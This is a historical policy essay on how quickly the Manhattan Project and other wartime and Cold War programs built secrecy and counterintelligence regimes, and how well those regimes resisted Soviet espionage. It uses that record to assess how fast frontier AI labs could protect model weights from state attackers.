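# How quickly wartime and crash scientific programs established secrecy and how well it held

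## What the historical comparison is meant to settle

Between the mid-1930s and the early 1960s, the United States and Britain secretly developed the atomic bomb, radar, methods of breaking enemy ciphers, a high-altitude spy aircraft and the first spy satellites. Especially in the wartime programs, the science began before security was in place, so officials had to investigate staff, fence off sites and stop publication while the work was under way. Archives on several sides have since opened, so historians can say roughly how long these security measures took to set up and which foreign powers got past them.

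People now use this history in arguments about artificial intelligence. Frontier AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have weak defenses against foreign intelligence services. Some people reply that a government that took the threat seriously could secure the labs quickly, as the US government secured the atomic bomb project from 1942. The comparison is meant to settle whether the historical record supports that reply.

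The Manhattan Project is already the usual reference point in AI policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a program modeled on the project, and that in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### Why speed matters

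Few people dispute that the labs are exposed. In 2024 RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security work, defined five levels of security for AI models. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations, which may involve about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion over several years. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had already conceded in its August 2026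 risk report that its safeguards do not cover state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws.

Much weaker attackers have also got in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that they did it by taking control of two employee accounts. Controlling an employee's account is far less serious than having a copy of the company's best model, but an intelligence service could start the same way.

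Such a service would most want the model weights, the file of numbers that constitutes a trained AI model. Whoever copies the file can run the model. A stolen model ordinarily loses value as its owner trains better ones, but if the model can do AI research by itself, the thief could run many copies of it to develop its successors. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from 2024, identifies this theft as the worst case and argues that it would eliminate any American lead. That lead may be small. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A thief would still need computers to run the model, and Axios also reports the view that China has not solved its problems with computing power and infrastructure.

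Estimates of how long hardening would take compare poorly with that figure. Hardening means raising an organization's security to the point where a capable attacker is likely to fail. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a top-priority government effort to need about 12 months to raise the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5. *Lock Down the Labs* says it probably takes many years. Neither estimate is firm, since Dean drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals and no lab has yet moved from level 3 to level 5.

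Still, even the shorter estimate exceeds Sacks's lead. A government that acted only when the dangerous model was nearly finished would have to either let the labs train it behind weak defenses or halt the work until the defenses were ready. A 12-month halt would use up a nine-month lead. A government that had started two years earlier could avoid this choice, which is why it matters so much how long earlier governments took.

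### The programs

Five programs supply most of the evidence. They differ a good deal in size and in whom they had to keep out.

- The atomic bomb, 1939–1945. Britain and the United States wanted a fission weapon before Germany had one. The Manhattan District, a US Army engineer organization, ran the project from mid-1942 at a cost of about $2 billion. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total who ever worked on it at well over 600,000. Germany was the enemy that its founders feared. The Soviet Union, an ally from 1941, was the power that got in.
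- Radar, 1935–1945. Radar finds aircraft, ships and surfaced submarines by their radio echoes. Britain began the work, and the main American laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened in late 1940 and grew to nearly 4,000 staff. The adversaries were Germany, which had good radar of its own, and Japan.
- Codebreaking, 1939–1945. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, had some 9,000 staff by early 1945. It read high-grade German, Italian and Japanese ciphers, and the British called the resulting intelligence Ultra.
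- The U-2 aircraft, from 1954. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Lockheed company built a jet that could photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. The first order was for 20 aircraft at roughly $22 million.
- The CORONA satellite, 1958–1972. The CIA and the US Air Force photographed the Soviet Union and China from orbit and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. The satellites returned more than 800,000 images.

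In headcount, an AI lab looks more like the radar laboratory than the bomb project, which dominates the public argument. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading American AI lab had broad access to its research secrets in late 2024, and expected about 2,000 through 2026.

### Clearance, compartmentalization and counterintelligence

A clearance is an official decision, after a background check, that a person may see secret information. Investigators go through criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives. AI Frontiers reports that the standard US check can take months or even years, which is a problem for any plan to secure an existing workforce quickly. The decision also relies on a prediction of how the person will behave, which will sometimes be wrong.

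Compartmentalization limits the damage from a leak by giving each person only the secret information that the job requires. At the Manhattan Project's sites, every employee wore a badge showing a photograph, job and clearance level, according to the Nuclear Museum. Construction workers and junior engineers generally had red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks demanded. Senior scientists had white badges and generally knew that the aim was an atomic bomb, so compartmentalization offered little protection against a spy among them. Most of the project's 600,000 workers did not know the aim because officials deliberately kept it from them, the historian Alexandra Levy says in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*

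Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping other states' spies, requires different methods from policing loose talk. The Manhattan Project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the main histories of atomic spying, quotes General Leslie Groves, the project's director, telling Congress after the war that his security apparatus had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, split responsibility for catching spies.

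### What a regime protects

A program may try to hide that it exists, how its product works, or the product itself. It can succeed at one and fail at another. The bomb project kept its existence from Germany and Japan, and from the American public and most of Congress, but Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. In August 1945 the US government deliberately stopped hiding the project's existence. It published an official account, the Smyth Report, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, but kept guarding the design details.

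The codebreakers mainly had to hide that their program existed, since an enemy who learned that Bletchley Park was reading a cipher could replace it. Both sides knew that radar existed, but its details were hard to protect because the sets flew over enemy territory, where a crash could give the enemy a working example. The U-2 needed a cover story, a false but plausible public explanation. This hid the program more from the public than from the Soviet Union, whose radar operators had tracked its flights over their country from 1956.

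AI labs advertise that their models exist, so the secrets left to guard are their algorithms and their model weights. Dean rates the protection of each separately. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, and an employee can take them by memorizing them. Dean considers it a serious breach if a lab loses about one kilobyte of its most useful recent findings in a month. The weights are much larger, about two terabytes by Dean's estimate, and are stored in data centers where a lab can restrict outgoing connections.

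The bomb project is a fair parallel for algorithmic secrets but a poor one for weights. Spies could not smuggle out a bomb, and the physical samples that *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* lists are tiny: 162 micrograms of uranium-235 from the physicist Alan Nunn May, and part of a trigger mechanism from the machinist David Greenglass. Even with the American design, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. The historian David Holloway estimates that without spies it would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. A thief who stole weights would need computers but no comparable industry, and none of the five programs had a product that could be copied exactly at almost no cost.

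Selling access to an AI system also puts its weights at risk. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report on security levels, told AI Frontiers that there is no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. A bomb in a guarded store does not carry this risk, but Ultra carried a similar one, because every military use of the intelligence risked revealing its source.

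### Measuring speed and success

Three measures make the programs comparable. The first is setup time, which runs from the decision to protect a program to a working security regime. Choosing the start date requires judgment. According to FAS's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a few physicists were urging secrecy on their colleagues in 1939, but the program's leaders turned it over to the Army in early 1942, partly because they thought the Army was best prepared to enforce secrecy. The claim about AI labs measures time from a government's decision to act, so the historical comparison should too. Choosing the end date also requires judgment. Here, a regime counts as working once its investigators, rules and guards are in place, even if someone defeats it.

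Time to first penetration is the interval between a program's start and the first known passing of its secrets to a foreign power. It shows whether the program's security was working soon enough, because later improvements cannot protect secrets that a foreign power already has.

Detection lag is the time between a penetration and its discovery by the program's own side. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British and then the joint bomb effort, began passing material to Soviet intelligence in 1941. British and American investigators identified him in 1949 through Venona, a US program that decrypted some Soviet intelligence cables, so the lag was about eight years. The public may learn of a penetration much later than the program's own side does. The physicist Ted Hall volunteered to the Soviets in 1944, and American intelligence learned of it from the cables after the war, but the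 public did not learn of it until 1995.

In Dean's scenario, the US government discovers a theft of weights within a month. Moving terabytes out of a data center may well leave traces that Fuchs's meeting with a courier did not. Even so, detection within a month is a far more optimistic assumption than the Fuchs case supports.

### Undiscovered spies and the bias in the record

All of these figures are based on spies who were eventually found. Aftergood (2014) reports in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that in 1944 the Manhattan Project's own historians recorded the official belief that prompt action had kept any substantial information from being passed. By then, Fuchs had been a source for about three years. Anyone judging the secrecy regime on the evidence available in 1944 would have called it a success.

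Because some spies remain undiscovered, every program looks at least as secure as it was. A newly discovered spy can move the date of first penetration earlier but never later. Recorded detection lags are also too short. Suppose a program had ten spies and caught four, after two, three, five and eight years. The record would show four spies and an average lag of four and a half years. It would omit the other six, whose lags are still running. The bomb project has at least one such case. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* lists a source of plutonium data whom nobody has identified.

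The bias varies across programs. Researchers know an unusual amount about the bomb project's spies from the Venona decrypts and from notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took in the Soviet archives. A program that nobody has examined in that way may seem to have had fewer spies for that reason alone.

A secrecy regime can also look strong because nobody tried hard to break it. The American bomb project kept its secrets from Germany, but Germany had less reason to look for them because it was not racing to build a bomb itself. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the German effort had foundered by mid-1942 without leaving the laboratory stage, and that the Americans learned this only late in the war.

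Forecasts about AI labs use the same undercount. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with privileged access at a leading American lab are already compromised, a rate chosen to match the five known spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important staff. The historical rate is a minimum because it excludes any spies who were never found.

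## Building the Manhattan Project's security organization, 1942–1944

When the Army took over the bomb project in mid-1942, civilian research committees had been running it under security rules for two years. The rules dated from June 1940, when the government's Committee on Uranium became part of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a new body that enlisted civilian scientists in military research. The NDRC expected to work mainly for the Army and Navy, so it adopted regulations that matched theirs. Its committees had to classify sensitive material, obtain clearances for all employees and compartmentalize information strictly, according to FAS. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which absorbed the uranium work in November 1941, kept these rules and added others to protect plants as it signed more contracts with industry.

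The scientists did not always follow the secrecy rules. In February 1942 James Conant, the NDRC's chairman, feared that the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, had grown careless, and asked the Army for help. The Army sent John Lansdale, a Cleveland lawyer and reserve officer on its intelligence staff. His memoir, *Military Service* (Lansdale 1987), describes the two weeks that followed. Posing as a lawyer who wanted to do some research before volunteering for the war, he took a room on campus and ate at the faculty club. He walked through two open gates with "no visitors" signs to the site of a new cyclotron, a machine for studying atoms, and found blueprints that he could easily have stolen. The construction superintendent mentioned a new explosive. A physicist at the club told him that the laboratory was trying to separate uranium-235 and that success would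 plainly win the war. Lansdale later returned in uniform and read extracts from his diary to the laboratory's staff.

By then the rules were 20 months old, and apparently nobody had been checking whether people obeyed them. Over the next two years, the Army mostly added staff to do this checking.

### The first year under the Army

Soon after becoming the first head of the Manhattan District in June 1942, Colonel James Marshall formed a Protective Security Section to cover personnel, plants and documents. Army regulations required little more of an engineer district, which normally built things and needed only routine local security. For a larger problem, such as espionage, the district had to call on G-2, the War Department's intelligence staff in Washington.

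Accounts differ on how soon that help arrived. In FAS's narrative, Marshall arranged for it while he was organizing the section, and G-2 gave the job to Lansdale. But Lansdale recalls having nothing to do with the project between mid-May and late September 1942, when General Groves, who had just taken charge of it, came to his office. If his memory was right, the project had no investigators assigned to it during its first summer under the Army. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was nominally responsible for subversion in the project until September, but Lansdale writes that "nobody had bothered to alert the FBI".

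Groves wanted a small staff and as few people as possible to know about the project. He therefore asked Lansdale to use the Army's existing investigators without telling their commanders why. The Army divided the country into regional commands, each with its own intelligence officers and agents of the Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC), the Army's investigative service. Lansdale visited each command with a letter from the head of G-2 and picked one officer, who from then on reported directly to him and bypassed the local intelligence chief and the commanding general. Lansdale himself answered in practice to Groves. In Washington, Lansdale's group worked under cover of a dull-sounding office, the Investigation Review Branch. It kept separate records and did the background investigations for clearances.

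This arrangement gave the project investigators across the country within months. Lansdale remembers "several hundred" officers and agents, which is hard to reconcile with later figures. When the project took over most of the network's CIC agents at the end of 1943, the new unit had places for only 162 people. He may have included people who worked on project cases only part of the time.

The District's headquarters got its own counterintelligence officers in February 1943, when G-2 transferred Captains Horace Calvert and Robert McLeod there to form an Intelligence Section. A separate section handled guards, documents and personnel, while Lansdale directed the wider network from the Pentagon. Calvert formally belonged to the District but, according to Lansdale, still reported to him on substantive matters.

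During 1943 the District also stationed investigators around the country. It eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena, California. The officer in charge usually worked out of the local area engineer's office and also served as that engineer's security officer. *John Lansdale, Jr*, a short Los Alamos biography, dates branch offices at all the project's installations to early 1943. FAS describes a slower process, in which the District posted people to the busiest areas as its staff grew.

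In July 1943 the District merged its two sections into one Intelligence and Security Section under Calvert, and in August it moved its headquarters from New York to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it was building plants to enrich uranium. The merger suited Groves, who believed he could watch security closely only if he centralized it. But the section was still minor, several levels down the District's hierarchy, and G-2 was still responsible for most of the project's counterintelligence.

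### A detachment of its own

The project acquired its own investigators partly because the Army was about to break up the organization it had been borrowing. The War Department had decided to move domestic counterintelligence out of G-2 from 1 January 1944 and leave most of it to the regional commands, so that G-2 could concentrate on work overseas. G-2 would also lose its central files on individuals. In National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves explains that under this arrangement, if a man under surveillance in New York moved to Baltimore, the Army's office there would know nothing about him.

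Lansdale tried to have his group exempted but failed. The group had grown too large to hide anyway, and he writes that by the end of 1943 running it outside regular channels was almost impossible. Groves decided to bring the investigators into the project, and the Army agreed.

The Army activated the project's CIC detachment on 18 December 1943, with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents. *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)* (Stewart, 2023) states that the detachment was responsible for all investigations in the District. Lansdale moved to Groves's Washington office on 7 January 1944 as his special assistant for security. In February the District made the Intelligence and Security Section a full division and placed it in the district engineer's office. Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons, an experienced intelligence officer, replaced Calvert, whom Groves sent to London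 to gather intelligence on foreign atomic work. Stewart calls the unit a "division" from August 1943, but FAS, whose account of the organization is much more detailed, dates the change to February 1944.

Recruiting people who already knew how to investigate saved time. Groves remembered choosing close to 200 men. The officers were mostly young lawyers, and many of the enlisted agents had been detectives or insurance adjusters. Groves also wanted a few people with unusual connections. One, the son of the head of New York's uniformed police, could get an introduction to any police department in the country. Another, a wealthy New Yorker known to headwaiters, followed suspects through nightclubs accompanied by his wife, who did not know what he was doing.

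By January 1945 the detachment had grown to 148 officers and 161 enlisted men. Tagg (2013), in *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*, notes that these 309 included technical specialists from outside the CIC. That is about one for every 400 employees in the project's peak workforce of nearly 129,000. The 309 did not include guards, military police or the division's many civilian staff.

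The division had six branches by then. Three dealt mainly with Oak Ridge, where one handled the guards, another the security of plants and shipments, and the third personnel cases and administration. The other three branches worked across the whole project. One ran security training and set rules for classified material, another coordinated the eleven field offices, and the last collected and evaluated the field agents' reports. This last branch replaced the central files that the Army had been giving up, at least for the project's own cases.

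### What the agents did

Much of the work was tracing loose talk to its source. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South gave sermons that contrasted the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the comparison to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless, according to FAS, which cites the official history. Most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand, an explanation of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again.

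As cases of suspected espionage seemed to increase in 1943, Groves had some of the District's agents go undercover in project offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and went through personnel records. Permanent surveillance squads followed suspects with telephoto cameras and concealed recorders. Agents posed as electricians, painters, tourists and gamblers. One worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, and another, hired as a bellhop, became bell captain within a few months, according to the page of the official history that Aftergood published.

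The most elaborate operation was at Berkeley, where Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash of the Army's Western Defense Command was investigating communists around the Radiation Laboratory by early 1943. Lansdale explains that Pash's men turned a suspect's telephone into a microphone by replacing its cord with one that had an extra wire. The wire bypassed the switch that normally disconnected the line, so the telephone picked up conversation in the room even when nobody was on a call. With the telephone company's help, they fed several of these lines into a switchboard in the basement of a rented house in Oakland and staffed it around the clock. They also had some luck when a sidewalk photographer took a picture of several men leaving a local Communist Party official's house. The men refused to buy the picture, so the agents following them bought it and used it to identify them.

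When the Army identified a spy, it generally avoided a trial. Lansdale thought some of the Berkeley suspects should have gone to jail, but a prosecution would have disclosed more secrets than it protected. The laboratory dismissed them instead. Where it could, the Army then drafted them and sent them to posts where they could do no harm, which required both conscription and remote places to send people.

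Groves wanted to hear of any suspected sabotage immediately, so agents investigated every fire, accident and breakdown without an obvious cause. When the first large magnets failed at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt bridging the gaps in its coil. They blamed the manufacturer's poor cleanliness. In another case, somebody had driven nails into power cables for the gaseous diffusion plant. Investigators never found the culprit but suspected disgruntled workers. They established no case of enemy sabotage during the war.

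Agents also guarded the project's most important scientists. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had an escort almost continuously, as did Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Enrico Fermi. Marshall had suggested using the guards as drivers, which hid their real job and made car accidents less likely. The guards could also watch the men they protected, and Pash recommended this for Oppenheimer.

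The more routine security work covered far more people. Inspectors visited contractors to see how they stored documents, and they read contractors' correspondence and stock registration statements for clues that an outsider might notice. When a contract ended, they made sure that the firm returned or protected its classified material. Security staff put reminders in pay envelopes and on telephones, and showed training films. Because most workers did not know what they were making, the staff could not tell them why secrecy mattered, and appealed instead to patriotism and loyalty toward the soldiers at the front.

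### What the official totals count

The best-known figures for this work come from the Manhattan District History, which the project's own staff wrote. Groves commissioned it in late 1944 and it runs to 36 volumes, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, an introduction to the declassified text. The volume on security reports these totals:

- more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information
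- corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material
- about 100 suspected espionage cases
- about 200 suspected sabotage cases
- more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion

The first two totals start only in September 1943, so they omit the project's first 15 months under the Army, when it had the fewest investigators. They also depend on how hard the investigators looked, since a project that hired more agents would record more leaks even if its employees talked no more than before. A case could concern anything from a harmless sermon to a serious disclosure. The total of more than 1,500 leak cases therefore shows that the organization was busy, but not how much secret information got out.

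The Manhattan Project's total of about 1,200 handling violations looks especially incomplete. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up, which would be around 1,500 a year. The total covers the whole project and probably more than a year, so it presumably omits most of the Los Alamos lapses.

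FAS's narrative says investigators found 100 cases of espionage, but the history itself calls them suspected cases. Some suspects were surely innocent. More important, the count leaves out Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, whom nobody suspected at the time. The total therefore doesn't show how well the project kept its secrets.

Sources also disagree about when officials confidently concluded that no substantial information had been passed. Aftergood dates the conclusion to 1944, but Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reposts a New York Times article that dates the Army's secret report on the project's security to December 1945. The later date seems more likely, since Groves did not commission the history until late 1944 and no project agent could have spent two years as a hotel clerk much before then. If so, the project's security staff still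 believed after the war that they had kept the spies out.

### Rivalry, and the rule that speed came first

Under a wartime agreement, the Army was responsible for catching spies in its own establishment and much of the munitions industry, the Navy did the same on its side, and the FBI took the rest. Once the Army was running the bomb project, it became responsible for the project's security, but many of the people its investigators were interested in were civilians on whom the FBI already had files. Lansdale set up a dedicated channel to the FBI and found the head of its communist desk a "gold mine of information".

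Lansdale's opinion of the FBI as a whole bordered on contempt. In his account, it sent other agencies its field agents' raw reports, full of hearsay, with a poor summary and no analysis. If an agency didn't then act as J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wanted, he would send copies to its superiors, sometimes as high as the White House. Lansdale also complained that the FBI seldom did surveillance well. But he was judging a rival, and the FBI's record was better than he suggested. It helped to uncover the Berkeley leaks in early 1943, and in April 1944 it detected a Soviet agent who had been collecting information from the project's Chicago laboratory.

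There was friction inside the project too. Parsons officially reported to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Marshall as district engineer, but he also personally kept Groves informed. Lansdale was supposed to advise Parsons but often gave him orders, sometimes to do things Nichols had forbidden, and Groves had to restrain Lansdale. These quarrels seem to have done little harm compared with the months when nobody had told the FBI about the project.

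Groves required every security decision, including clearances, to serve the completion of the bomb, because "speed of accomplishment was paramount", as he later put it. He would not delay the work for security, so security measures generally had to catch up. With scientists scarce, the project weighed the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute, and it accepted some people, including Oppenheimer, whom an agency concerned only with security would have refused. Groves made other concessions for the same reason, such as dropping his plan to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform and under military discipline after many of the scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected.

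### Whether it was built from scratch

The project inherited its basic security rules from the NDRC, which had modeled them on those of the Army and Navy. It took its investigators from the CIC, which already had a training school and a standard report form. When Lansdale joined the War Department in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, he found the Army's investigative organization embryonic but in fairly good shape. He was appalled, however, by reports that declared people disloyal based on rumor, and he was soon reviewing other officers' conclusions. Groves could also draw on the FBI's files and on lawyers and policemen already in the military.

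The Manhattan Project added a security force that worked only for the project and reported to its head. The force had its own files, field offices across the country and undercover agents among the project's employees. FAS credits the system with several innovations that later became standard in government security programs.

The security organization took an estimated 18 to 20 months to set up, counting from June 1942, when Marshall became district engineer, to the detachment's activation in December 1943 or the full division's creation in February 1944. Counting from Groves's appointment in September 1942, it took 15 to 17 months. Either way, this is how long a country at war needed to adapt an existing military counterintelligence service to a new program.

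The estimate is for a mature organization, and parts of it worked sooner. By February 1943, eight months after the Army took over, Lansdale's network was operating in the regional commands, and that spring Army investigators at Berkeley identified a group of laboratory employees who were passing information to the Soviet Union. But Los Alamos did not begin censoring personal mail until December 1943, months after its scientists had arrived. The detachment then nearly doubled during 1944, so the District evidently considered its force at the start of that year too small.

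## Keeping research and news out of print

Physicists tried to stop publication of uranium research three years before the Army took over the bomb project. Their first attempt, in early 1939, failed in about two months. A second, in 1940, was working within weeks, although the scientists ran it themselves and cooperation was voluntary.

### Szilard's attempt of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He saw that a chain reaction might be used to make a bomb, so he patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard also proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in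 Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science. They also suspected from the patents that Szilard was after money.

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later explained that both men wanted to be cautious, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

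On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's foremost nuclear physicist. He warned that uranium bombs might be possible and said he might later send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

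The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr went along too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

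Joliot-Curie refused to join the agreement. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), attributed this to a single letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who used the participants' papers and recollections, found broader reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the open exchange of science. He also feared that if others published first, his group would struggle to fund its research on nuclear power, which he expected long before any bomb. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting the pact, and he could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to it. Even if they all did, he thought copies of the manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

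Szilard wanted the Americans to stay silent anyway. They would then know the French results while the French would not know theirs, and he thought this would eventually persuade Joliot-Curie to agree. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, judged secrecy hopeless, and the papers went to press.

On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists to the War Office. The paper helped start the German research that Szilard had feared.

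### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard pressed the US government's uranium committee to act, but in April 1940 the only answer he got was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

By then Szilard was already asking individual scientists not to publish. He had held back a paper of his own, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and had persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. His most important success was keeping a finding about carbon unpublished. A reactor like Szilard's needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi had just shown that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but Pegram had changed his mind since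 1939 and asked Fermi to keep it secret.

German scientists later measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to judge, since the German effort had other weaknesses, but this is the clearest case in which withholding one number probably kept an enemy pursuing the wrong approach. Withholding it also hurt the Allies, because French physicists who had escaped to England favored deuterium too, and the British followed them in dismissing carbon.

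In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realized that this was the easiest route to a bomb. At Szilard's request, he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the paper. But on 15 June the same journal printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

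The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was setting up a formal system to review papers through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to around the start of June. Editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing. He circulated them by mail to the other five members of a subcommittee on uranium and told the editors its decision. Authors whose papers were withheld could expect eventual publication, with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. This addressed one of Joliot-Curie's objections, the fear of losing credit. Szilard had wanted to go further and pay young physicists for the papers they gave up.

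The subcommittee controlled American publication on fission within a few weeks of Breit's proposal, or within two or three months if the earlier date for the proposal is correct. The Army later took 18 to 20 months to build its security organization. Breit's task was much easier because nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. The timing also helped, as France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

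According to Smyth, the system was still nominally in force in June 1945 but was hardly used, because most physicists had gone into war work. The promise to authors outlasted the war. In a statement of February 1946, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Lawrence and five other scientists recommended releasing research that the project had withheld (APS News, 2024).

### What readers could infer from the gaps

A specialist who followed the journals could notice that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, noticed this while serving in the Red Army. According to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990), he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany contained nothing about fission. He correctly inferred that scientists there were working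 on it in secret. He asked Stalin to take up the question and complained that Stalin's science officials had ignored his earlier letters.

The letter's effect is uncertain. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it might have helped revive Soviet interest, but said the real cause was still unclear. Stalin also had better evidence, because Klaus Fuchs had been passing material to Soviet intelligence since 1941. In November 1942 Stalin asked four leading scientists how seriously to take his information about a possible bomb, and then ordered a project. Flyorov's inference probably supported what the spies were reporting.

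Breit's subcommittee had let harmless papers through, which might have made the gap less obvious, but by 1942 few American physicists were still doing work that produced such papers. The censorship was also public knowledge. During the war, TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

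### Asking the press for silence

Newspapers and radio stations were harder to manage than physics journals because there were thousands of them. The Office of Censorship, which President Roosevelt created in December 1941 under the newsman Byron Price, relied on requests. It had no legal power to punish editors who ignored them, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The office issued its first code for the press on 15 January 1942, less than six weeks after Pearl Harbor. Its *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) addressed each station manager as a "voluntary censor".

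TIME observed that the press code ruled out virtually any news of the American war effort that the government had not approved. Price could have stretched the code to absurd lengths, the magazine added, but few editors expected him to.

The code did not specifically cover atomic research until 28 June 1943, a year after the Army took over the bomb project, when Price sent editors a confidential note asking them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission or atomic splitting in connection with war work. The note went to about 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station, according to the history website Flying Cars and Food Pills. It also listed materials, including uranium and heavy water, and added as decoys some elements with no importance to the bomb, such as hafnium and ytterbium.

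The decoys could hide which material mattered most, but the note still revealed to more than 13,000 newsrooms that atomic energy had something to do with the war. Price accepted this small disclosure to prevent a larger one in print.

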